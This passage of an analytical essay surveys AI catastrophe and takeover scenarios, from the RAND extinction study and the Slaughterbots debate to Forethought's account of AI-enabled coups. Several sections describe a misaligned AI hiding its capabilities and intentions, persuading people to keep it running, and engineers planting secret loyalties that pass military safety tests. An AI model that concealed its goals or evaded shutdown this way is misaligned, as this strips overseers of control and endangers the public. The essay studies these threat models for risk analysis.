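| One year | 32 million | 260 |
| Six months | 61 million | 140 |
| Three months | 273 million | 30 |

Even the slowest of these rates is far faster than that of the present world economy, which takes about twenty years to double. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their figure partly by noting that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't produce car factories, and it buys its steel, electronics and electricity from elsewhere. They also note that plants and insects can double in weeks, and suggest that very advanced robots might eventually do the same. If that happened before the attack, there would be far more robots than the table shows.

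On the table's assumptions, though, people would outnumber the robots by at least thirty to one. The robots could still win, since they could be fast, well armed and perfectly coordinated, and soldiers have often controlled populations much larger than themselves. But killing billions of people one at a time would be slow, and survivors would hide, shoot back or attack the power supply. A pathogen avoids that problem because its victims spread it.

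Robots make better weapons if the attacker has a smaller aim or can use them to set off something more destructive. Vermeer and colleagues imagine a hostile state or a misaligned AI attacking the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work within the danger area, and the ports account for a third of US container capacity.

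This attack might need only hundreds or thousands of machines, because burning fuel would cause most of the damage. It would be catastrophic but wouldn't end humanity or even the United States. Vermeer and colleagues still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They worry most that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving an enemy.

### Fighting without soldiers

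Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a superior intelligence would have little reason to send humanoid soldiers against people. In a passage that LADbible quotes, they write that a superintelligent enemy "will not offer a fair fight". It would hide its full capabilities and its intentions, and an army of metal soldiers would reveal both.

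*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that robots would not be hard for an AI to get. The AI could hack them or trick people into giving it control of them. AI companies might also put it in charge of whole fleets and be proud of their boldness. The longer AI takes to become very intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to control. But it might not need any, because two human assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

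The book includes a similar story, described in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in which a superintelligence designs a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. The AI knows that people will turn to it for cures. For an AI seeking power, one advantage over the mass killings in the other stories is that many victims can still work, and they have a strong reason to keep the AI's computers running because they think it can save them.

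One reply is that intelligence doesn't remove physical limits. The best chess player in the world cannot win with only a king, and a superior planner may likewise see moves that nobody else can and still have no way to win. An AI designing a virus might have to wait for cells to grow and experiments to finish, and it couldn't easily test whether a disease would spread among people without letting it spread. Its two assistants might talk, make mistakes or work out what they were helping with.

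This reply is reasonable, but Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer. The AI can prepare many plans, and only one needs to work. A critic can find serious problems in every published story and still be wrong about the danger. The answer is weaker if a failed attempt alerts people while they can still shut the AI down. An AI that gets only one attempt has to be fairly sure of its plan, so the uncertainties of biology would matter much more.

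Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that the AI in the race ending has superhuman abilities, while its human opponents have almost none. He thinks death by bioweapon would be "far from the slam-dunk" it appears to be in the story if both sides had such abilities. Defenders with equally good AI might detect an unfamiliar pathogen early and design treatments before the attacker could trigger it. Buterin also wants individuals to have AI systems that are loyal to them and run on their own computers.

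Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in an online discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending humanity never works out how to make AI systems loyal. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the defenders' AI would be loyal to them. Buterin's defence has a decent chance if only one company makes a misaligned AI while others make trustworthy ones, but if every powerful AI is misaligned, giving more of them to the defenders could make things worse. In the race ending, the Chinese AI notices what its American rival is doing and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone.

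Biological weapons also feature in less speculative discussions of AI risk, such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The article, which followed warnings from researchers at Anthropic, divides the danger into people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, and lists biological and chemical weapons among the means.

### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND took on the grim task of checking whether AI could kill every human being. They published the result in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, who is also the first author of the paper on robots, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

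The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

They concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not wipe out humanity. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, they would not spread radiation over all the world's usable farmland or throw up as much ash as the meteor that killed off the dinosaurs. Billions might die, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the bombs to reach everyone.

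Pathogens were more dangerous, and the team thought that somebody could probably design a combination that killed nearly everyone it reached. It would be harder for an AI to reach communities that had cut themselves off when they heard what was happening. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,300. Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

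Robots become far more useful at this stage, which is when the drones attack in *AI 2027*. The earlier example has one robot for about 1,660 people, but if only 800,000 people were alive, the same 5 million robots would outnumber them by about six to one. Most of those robots would still be useless because they are factory arms. The main difficulty would be finding people in forests, on islands and under the sea, and sending machines to places with no roads or charging points.

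The third method was heating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of some industrial gases would, because they trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. That is less than the weight of plastic people make each year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that this was "a true extinction threat" and might disprove the hypothesis, but the researchers were not sure what AI would contribute to it. They also considered combinations, such as a disease followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving towns.

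In all of these scenarios, according to RAND, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing human extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The list is similar to the five conditions for a Terminator scenario. Control of physical systems covers the first two conditions, the aim is the third, and the last item is the fifth. Persuasion and concealment help the AI defeat the defences, because people are unlikely to switch off a machine they trust. Vermeer thinks that an AI missing any one of the four would fail to cause extinction, but that somebody could plausibly create one with all of them, perhaps by accident.

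RAND's findings are only modest evidence of safety. Its three researchers could have missed a serious threat, or ruled one out because it didn't meet the high standard set by "conclusively". They also studied known dangers, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an opponent that might invent new ones. Probably no study could answer that objection, because researchers can't measure a weapon that nobody has thought of.

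Extinction also requires much more than takeover does. A takeover could succeed while hundreds of thousands of people survived in the mountains. In the story by Wasil and colleagues, the pandemics only have to reduce the population significantly. Even Skynet's nuclear attack would not count as extinction. RAND's result on nuclear weapons suggests that some people would survive such an attack, but it does not suggest that they would win the war that followed.

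Vermeer opposes stopping AI development to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe, because people care about AI's benefits. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. The last three would also help against human attackers, so they make sense even to someone who finds an AI-driven catastrophe far-fetched.

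### Power, parts and repair

The RAND researchers also considered an AI that sprays a virus from drones. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, they write that if the virus killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The drones would run out of charge first, and the AI would stop once the data centres lost electricity and ran out of fuel for their backup generators.

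In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, researcher Ajeya Cotra describes what AI would need to survive without people. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it has the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed every human, such a population would keep the power stations running, repair whatever broke and mine new raw materials.

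Each of those jobs depends on the others. A robot needs electricity every few hours, and somebody has to repair the grid's lines and replace its transformers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some transformers take years to replace even when human industry is working normally. The robot also needs new motors, batteries and joints as the old ones wear out. The computers that control it need chips, and the most advanced chips are made mostly in Taiwan, in factories that depend on specialised machines and materials from many other countries. An AI with excellent designs for all these things might still have nobody to assemble them.

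The upkeep problem also limits the AI's choice of weapons. A nuclear war or a cyberattack on the grid would hurt people badly, but it would also damage the AI's own power supply. Disease is more convenient because it leaves buildings and machines intact, but it still removes the workers who maintain them. The newsletter Understanding AI has pointed out that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

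The biggest gap in the story told by Hendrycks and colleagues is how the AI gets electricity while it rebuilds. After attacking with hacked humanoids, their AI has all the time it needs to rebuild, but it can't wait decades for power. The best defence of the story is that the AI wouldn't have to keep the whole economy running. It could shut down everything except one data centre with its own solar panels, and take spare servers, batteries and robot parts from abandoned warehouses. With no human customers to serve, the existing chips might last for many years, but the AI would have to learn to make new ones before they failed.

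That seems possible for a patient AI, but the repair robots would have to be good enough before the attack began. A few thousand machines that could fix almost anything would be more useful to it than 5 million factory arms. The fifth condition is therefore more important than the first in the AI-driven version. Counting robots is a rather poor way to measure the danger, because their skill matters more, especially at the repair jobs that people still do for them.

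The AI might not have to build this workforce secretly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on automated industry, describes people first doing physical work under AI direction, then losing more and more of it to increasingly capable robots. People could choose to stop before robots did everything, but economic incentives would push them to continue. *AI 2027* follows much the same path, with investors and governments paying for the factories. Its AI meets the fifth condition largely by being helpful, and waits until then to attack.

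One reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do today, so that computers will still need us. The idea has some appeal because inspectors could see a humanoid robot much more easily than an AI's goals. But the ban would have to apply nearly everywhere, and any country that ignored it would gain cheap labour and probably a stronger army. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that governments could restrict such robots broadly without harming their economies. They prefer a more limited approach, with specialised designs, compulsory security standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

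People can also depend on robots. In the attack on the Californian ports, Vermeer and colleagues expect that too few people would know how to repair the damage if robots had already taken over that work. The survivors would then have to decide whether to switch the robots back on.

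## Slaughterbots and attacks with small drones

*Slaughterbots* is a short film from 2017 in which unknown attackers send swarms of palm-sized drones to kill politicians and students. It is the best-known depiction of a Terminator scenario in which people direct the robots. Its drones do all the killing, whereas those in the AI takeover stories mostly hunt down the survivors of a disease.

The idea came from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game". In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described meeting a very senior American defence official who had checked with his experts and told him, in all seriousness, that autonomous weapons could not take over the world like Skynet. Russell was worried about something else, and he concluded that if this official had missed the point, probably everyone had.

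### The film

Russell wrote a one-page outline, but little of it ended up in the script. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, commissioned the film, and Space Digital produced it, according to *VIRAL SHORT*, a page on the director's website.

The film opens with the head of a fictional arms company presenting a new drone to a cheering audience. The drone sits in his hand, dodges when he reaches for it, recognises faces and attacks a dummy with a small explosive charge. He calls nuclear weapons obsolete and says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. News reports then show that somebody has got hold of the drones and used them to kill. The victims include one side of the US Senate and more than 8,000 students at universities around the world, according to ChannelNews' *AI Experts Make A Movie, In Bid To Stop New Killer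 drones*. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists.

He presented the film in Geneva, at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted alongside the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). IBTimes UK's *Who is Stuart Russell?* gives the date as 13 November 2017. The film had more than two million views within six weeks.

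### Killing without recruits

Russell argues that autonomous drones would let someone carry out a massacre with fewer people. Anyone who plans one by ordinary means has to find many people who are willing to kill, arm them and keep them quiet. Remote-controlled drones still require many people, because each needs a pilot while it flies. A drone that picks out its own victims needs no pilot, so an attacker can kill more people by buying more drones, without recruiting more people willing to kill.

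The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) made the same case before the film, arguing that autonomous weapons are strategically important more because they are scalable than because of any superiority over human soldiers. Russell says that once a machine can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". In the interview with Crowder, he compares this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps.

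Suppose each drone attack occupies a pilot for ten minutes. Carrying out 10,000 attacks within an hour would then take about 1,700 pilots. Thirty pilots working two hours a day could carry out the same number in four weeks, but the police and the army would have those four weeks to find them. Autonomy would let a small group do in an hour what otherwise takes either a large organisation or a long time.

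Russell thinks an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who are better at the job for now. In his view, autonomy becomes an advantage when an attack involves tens of thousands of drones. This is hard to test, because most drone attacks in recent years have had pilots and most have been far smaller.

Autonomy also replaces only the pilots. People still have to build, store, move and launch the drones, and ten thousand drones are hard to hide. But these people might not know what the drones are for, and none of them has to look at a victim. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on the people behind unmanned war, warns that current trends might increase the risk to civilians, "not despite human control of its machines, but because of it". Russell's film is an extreme example of that danger, since its drones work exactly as intended.

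### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre published the best-known criticism of the film, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), in IEEE Spectrum a month after the screening. He had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Crowder, 2018, *Don’t fear the robopocalypse*). He agreed that terrorists with swarms of killer drones would be terrible, but he called the film "very much science fiction" and thought its polish hid the gaps in its logic.

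Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in it:

- governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defences against them exist;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They argued that the film's main claim follows logically from autonomy, because a few people can launch any number of weapons that need no individual supervision.

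They pointed out that mass production had already begun. Their example, which appears in the parts of the reply reprinted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was the Switchblade, a small drone designed for use against people. This answers only part of Scharre's objection. The Switchblade has a wingspan of 0.6 metres, so it is not palm-sized, and it still needs a soldier to guide it to its target. Armies also buy it to fight other armies, while Scharre was asking who would order millions of drones to kill civilians.

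Demand has since moved closer to what Russell warned about. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article written after China's military parade of September 2025, describes drones in Ukraine and the Middle East as rapidly changing the nature of warfare. China included AI-powered drones in that parade, but an American plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short of expectations. Governments clearly want small drones in large numbers, but none has announced a stockpile for killing a city's population. This gives Scharre some support, but it may not last because the drones' owners could change their intentions.

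The evidence on terrorists is closer to what he expected. The Islamic State has used small drones as flying bombs, and somebody tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019). The largest early example in this debate is an attack on a Russian base in Syria at about the time of Russell's reply. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, says it involved 31 homemade drones. These groups could clearly get drones and, at least in Syria, coordinate them. But 31 is far fewer than thousands, and coordinating strikes on universities across the world would be much harder than attacking one base. The newsletter article still predicts that low prices will make terrorists more likely to acquire such weapons.

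Scharre argued that terrorists would struggle to get good drones in bulk, though he didn't deny that they could build crude versions themselves. So far they do seem to have struggled. Neither this objection nor the one about coordination applies to a government that owns the drones and has an army to organise the launch. The film never reveals who the attackers are, so its scenario doesn't depend on their being terrorists.

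Russell told Crowder in 2017 that the drones required good engineering but no new research, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce them in less than two years. In 2018, the Swiss government's drone centre set off a small charge against a model head and concluded that a real victim would have very little chance of surviving. This supports Russell on one point, but the test did not address whether a drone could find its victim.

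Nearly nine years after the film, nobody has publicly reported an attack like the one it shows. This counts against the impression a viewer might get that such attacks would follow almost automatically once the parts were available. Russell's estimate could still be right, since he was describing what a determined programme could do and perhaps nobody has attempted one.

### How many drones get through

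Scharre argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and entangle small drones. He said even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones in, but Scharre answered that defenders could use several layers of defence. He later told Breaking Defense that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures.

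Russell knew of no defence that worked. He mentioned a naval laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, after focusing on it for quite a while, and doubted that it would do much against a swarm. Defenders could send up swarms of their own, but would have to keep them ready almost everywhere someone might attack. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but it is less useful against these drones because they have no pilot.

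The death toll from a drone attack would depend heavily on how many drones the defences stop. Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 drones and half of those that get past the defences kill one person each. (Russell thought 50% reliability would be good enough for such a weapon.) If the defences stop none, 5,000 people die. If they stop 90%, the number falls to 500, and if they stop 99%, to 50. At 99.9% it falls to 5, which would still be a terrible crime but would not make the drones a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. No city has faced such an attack, so all these percentages are assumptions.

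An attacker can respond by sending more drones, but how much this helps depends on the type of defence. Chicken wire over every window stops roughly the same share of drones however many arrive, but a laser that handles one target at a time can stop only a certain number, and the rest get through. The table compares a defence that stops nine drones in ten with one that can stop 900 before the attack is over.

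| Drones launched | Get through if the defence stops nine in ten | Get through if the defence can stop 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 99,100 |

The two defences work equally well against 1,000 drones, but against 10,000, the one with a fixed capacity lets through nine times as many as the other. Scharre's chicken wire and Russell's laser therefore imply different answers to whether an attacker with ten times as many drones would kill ten times as many people or far more.

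A real defence would combine several methods. Wire would not protect people outdoors, but few people would still be outdoors after the first hour. Later attacks would also lose the advantage of surprise. *Breaking Defense* compares the tactic to hijacking airliners with box cutters, which might work only once. The first attack could still be very bad because cities have so little protection. Weaver, a computer security researcher, calls defending them a hard research problem, partly because governments cannot spread secret military systems over a city or put them in the back of police cars. He fears that "the slaughterbots are coming" and wants governments to pay for the research now so that manufacturers can produce defences quickly when they are needed.

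On balance, Scharre was right that countermeasures exist, and Russell was right that a method that protects a base may not protect a city. Cost makes cities even harder to protect than bases. An army can afford to surround an airfield with guns and sensors, but an attacker can choose any street in the world, including streets in countries that cannot afford such defenses.

### Limiting the supply

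If defences have a fixed capacity, keeping the number of drones low matters a great deal, and Russell hopes a treaty would do this. He concedes that nobody can stop people from making a few. His model is the treaty on chemical weapons, which are also easy to make. Recipes are on the internet, but nobody mass-produces the weapons, because governments have banned them and chemical companies have to check who is ordering large quantities. He would like drone makers to verify their customers and report big orders in the same way. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), two expert speakers at the 2017 Geneva meeting also said that inspectors could verify a ban much as they do for chemical weapons.

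Scharre thought a ban would not address the threat, because terrorists who build their own weapons would ignore it. He also thought it might not even cover the drones in the film, because they kill fairly selectively. Russell and his co-authors replied that the historical record contradicts the claim that a ban would fail.

The chemical comparison is helpful but not exact. A drone for filming weddings is much closer to a weapon than most industrial chemicals are to nerve gas, and the remaining difference is partly software, which anyone can copy. But drones are hardware, and for some years one company, DJI, made about 70% of consumer drones. A few large manufacturers are much easier to regulate than thousands of programmers. Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years below 50%.

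In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Scharre still worried that autonomous weapons could make wars move too fast for people to control, much as automated trading can crash a stock market before anyone can react. That kind of catastrophe could happen even if the weapons belonged to responsible governments and terrorists never stole any.

### Far from extinction

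The film's death toll is a little over 8,000, or about one in a million people worldwide. If somebody launched a million drones and each killed one person, one person in 8,300 would die. That would be among the worst atrocities in history, but more than 99.98% of humanity would survive.

Turchin estimates that killing everyone with small drones would cost $300 billion. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes one drone per person, since these drones destroy themselves, at $30 each, the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018. He thinks a superpower might spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon. He also assumes that every drone works and that delivery is free. If defences stopped nine in ten, the attacker would need ten times as many, at a cost of $3 trillion. Small drones can fly for only about ten minutes, so someone would have to carry them to within a kilometre or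 two of every person on Earth, including those in the mountains and on remote islands. RAND's researchers found the same obstacle to killing everyone with nuclear weapons.

The film's sales pitch looks less absurd at the same price of $30 a drone, because $25 million buys about 830,000 drones, or one for each person in half of a city of 1.7 million. But a $30 drone is a toy with a camera, not a weapon, and the calculation again works only if nothing fails and nobody fights back.

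Turchin still thinks drones could become a global threat if they cost less than a dollar each, if defences lagged behind, if governments built swarms as strategic weapons against civilians, and if all this happened before more advanced AI arrived. Even then, he thinks swarms alone would be unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. He also thought industry might be able to produce tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Most of the decade has passed, and the United States has had trouble fielding thousands, which suggests that his estimate was much too high.

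An attacker who only wants to kill a particular group, paralyse a government or frighten a population into obedience may need to kill no more than a few thousand people. Holding conquered territory is harder, because small drones cannot govern it. *Ghost in the Machine* cites an old warning by the American general Matthew Ridgway against trying to win wars the "cheap and easy way", from the air and sea, because this can lead to a loss of control on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers can repair.

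### One cleaning robot

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, contains a story about a much smaller attack, carried out with a single robot. The story is written as an interim police report on a bombing at the German finance ministry. A SweepBot, a cleaning robot of the same make as the ministry's own, enters the building and joins the others. For a while it collects litter and sweeps corridors. When it recognises the finance minister, Dr. Brenda Gusmile, it stops cleaning and heads towards her, and a bomb hidden inside it kills her and wounds members of her staff.

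This case involves only one machine, so it doesn't meet the condition that dangerous machines exist in large numbers. It is an assassination, and people have always been able to carry those out without robots. But it does show a use for autonomy that Russell's argument leaves out. He said that an attacker with only a few drones may as well fly them himself. Because the SweepBot was autonomous, whoever sent it could be in another country when the bomb went off, and there was no radio signal to trace. Russell, Tegmark and Toby Walsh did worry about anonymity in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, but for attacks that kill thousands.

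The defences in the story fail because a cleaning robot attracts no attention in a building that already has many of them. Chicken wire and lasers would not have helped. Nor would a rule that manufacturers must report large orders, because the killer needed only one robot. The investigators trace it to an office supply shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash. Shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred of the same model every week, and the police have no other leads.

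## Robot soldiers and the seizure of power

Unlike whoever sent the cleaning robot to kill the German finance minister, a ruler who wants to attack his own population does not have to hide from the police. He commands them, and usually the army as well, but police officers and soldiers can refuse his orders. If robots that obeyed every order replaced them, one person might be able to overthrow a government or carry out a massacre with hardly any human help.

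Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize control of a state illegally. Forethought considers the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the heads of companies that build the most advanced AI. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies run internally, an ordinary coup takes many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI could manage without them.

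The AI in Forethought's account is far more capable than any that existed when the account was published. It is better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and it controls robots that can fully replace soldiers.

### People who can refuse

Even dictators need people to drive the tanks and guard the prisoners, and any of these people may refuse, stall or warn the other side. All three happened during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991.

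Senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. They sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, set up his headquarters in its parliament building, and crowds built barricades around it. On the first day, an officer of a tank battalion outside the building declared his loyalty to Yeltsin.

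The next day the plotters decided to storm the building. The commanders of two special forces units chosen for the assault argued that it would end in bloodshed and tried to get it cancelled. A general secretly told the defenders to expect the attack at two in the morning. That night three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. Robots would have carried out the order to attack, but the special forces never moved in, and in the morning the army began to leave. Sebestyen (2026) says in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* that the army's refusal to fire on protesters guaranteed the plot's failure.

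Soldiers' refusal to obey is an unreliable safeguard, though. In 1989, Chinese troops fired on protesters in Beijing. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to figures Forethought cites. Just sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't step in. A plotter with a small force of robots could succeed in the same way, so the danger begins well before robots replace a whole army.

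### Twenty commanders or two

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If robots do most of the work and the plotter needs only two commanders, the chance that both comply is 81%.

The 12% figure holds only if one refusal is enough to stop the coup. If the plan could survive three refusals, it would go ahead about 87% of the time even with 20 commanders. The example also treats the commanders' decisions as independent, but real commanders watch each other.

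Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of the people he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They backed the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup is succeeding and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

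Suppose in the example that a coup looks likely to succeed in 80% of cases, and each commander then refuses only 1% of the time. In the other 20%, success looks doubtful, and each commander refuses 46% of the time. Each commander's overall chance of refusing is still 10%.

| How the commanders decide | All 20 comply | Both of two comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 12% | 81% |
| Each is influenced by whether the coup looks like winning | 65% | 84% |
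| All follow the same signal | 90% | 90% |

Twenty commanders are a much weaker check on a coup if they take their cues from one another than if each decides independently. The plotter's best tactic is therefore to look certain to win. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers do this without any robots. They hack the AI system that advises the whole army, and it tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over.

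The same effect can also ruin a coup. Once its success looks doubtful, the chance that all 20 commanders in the example comply falls to about one in 225,000. In Moscow, Soviet television showed the acting president's hands trembling at a press conference, and the evening news showed Yeltsin speaking on top of a tank.

If one robot obeys an order, others running copies of the same software will too, so ten thousand of them provide no more of a check on whoever commands them than one. Their behavior may also not depend on who is winning, in which case a speech from a tank would not affect it.

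### Robots loyal to one leader

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. The simplest is for a government to openly build AI systems that obey one person.

In its military example, tensions with a rival country are rising and officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out some illegal orders, which could include an order to seize power.

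Robot soldiers could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one when they were deployed. The head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, and generals who expect a war are in a hurry to deploy the robots. Today, the human operators of military AI make the legal judgements. That is sensible while there are many operators, but it gives little protection against a coup if one person can send orders to thousands of machines.

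Loyal AI would also help the ruler after the coup. A general strike, like the one Yeltsin called for in 1991, is a serious threat to rulers who need the strikers' work. Forethought expects that AI workers could make strikes ineffective and would even let a ruler replace the people who helped him take power. An ordinary dictator needs most of the country's workers, so he meets the fifth condition, doing without his victims' labour, only while he leaves most of the country alone. If the economy were fully automated, he could attack any part of the country and still meet that condition.

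### Secret loyalties

The second mechanism is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group over its lawful users. An army could buy robots that seem to respect the chain of command and find out much later that they answer to somebody else. In Forethought's main example, that person is the head of an AI company:

1. He replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
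2. He tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
4. The latest generation designs military robots, perhaps for defence contractors who have to use the company's AI to stay competitive.
5. The robots pass the army's safety tests, go into service and wait for his order.

Somebody would have given these robots their hidden goal on purpose, but the army would find it hard to tell them apart from misaligned robots that were hiding their goals.

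Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. At the time, training a system to deceive took a lot of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to discover. The first step of the plan is important because it removes the engineers who would notice. After that, the head of the company in theory needs no human accomplices. He still needs his AI systems to actually be loyal to him, and he would have few people left to check that they are.

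### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

In the third mechanism, a few people have AI that is much better than everybody else's, and they use it to take over other people's robots or to build their own. This can happen even if nobody has built disloyal robots.

In Forethought's hacking scenario, a government has centralised AI development, and only the president and a few officials can use the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes the president, he breaks into many military AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Even different kinds of military machine could share the same flaws if one company's AI designed most of them in a rush, which makes such a broad attack more plausible.

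In another scenario, a company's AI invents years' worth of technology in months, and the company builds a vast number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture tiny drones. The drones neutralise key officials and patrol the capital while he declares himself head of state.

Forethought says that anyone who tried to raise a private army today would attract attention long before it was strong enough to seize power, because the work takes many people a long time. AI could do the design work much faster and without human witnesses. Manufacturing is harder to hide, since factories use land, electricity and raw materials. In the scenario, the company gets around this by building its factories openly, for ordinary business, and converting them at the last moment. The government would still have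 had years, or at least months, to notice that one firm owned most of the country's robots.

### Humanoid robots in the field

Armies are already testing humanoids, with modest results. In September 2026 the US Army named five winners of its xTechHumanoid competition, which had drawn 103 proposals. Ten finalists had received $25,000 each, and nine of them demonstrated their technology at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, on 9 and 10 September, according to LB.ua's *Армія США обрала пятьох переможців конкурсу з робототехніки xTechHumanoid* (2026).

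Two of the winning entries were power systems, one was a set of touch sensors for robot fingertips, and another was software for turning a commander's intent into separate actions for humanoid robots. IHMC Robotics won with a complete robot, Alex, which has armour and can work partly on its own and partly under human control. Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) describes video of Alex walking through a field in response to voice commands, then through woods while a person steered it by remote control. Alex picked up a small shovel and tried to put dirt into a bucket but missed, and it later collapsed and was carried away on a stretcher.

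Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, told Military Times that each of the Army's requirements went beyond the current state of the art. He said no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep working for 24 hours. That standard is rather harsh, since no human soldier can do it either. But current robots have trouble using a shovel, and they are a long way from being able to search a building or arrest a politician.

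Another American company, Foundation, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026, mainly to test them on reconnaissance. Infostart's *Már az ukrán hadszíntéren vannak a humanoid robotok* (2026) reports that Foundation also has research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Ukraine uses many more robots that are not humanoid. Its ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, some of them to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded.

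Mike LeBlanc, Foundation's co-founder and a former Marine, thinks humanoids will be able to get into military vehicles, pick up rifles and stand behind heavy machine guns, because armies design these for the human body. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* he says that people stop finding such a robot frightening when they think of the alternative, "someone's son or daughter". Early interest, however, has been in using humanoids to maintain aircraft.

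His argument is strong when soldiers face an enemy army but weaker when they face a crowd of their fellow citizens, because a human soldier might refuse to shoot. An army that bought robots to spare its soldiers in war would also have them available against such a crowd.

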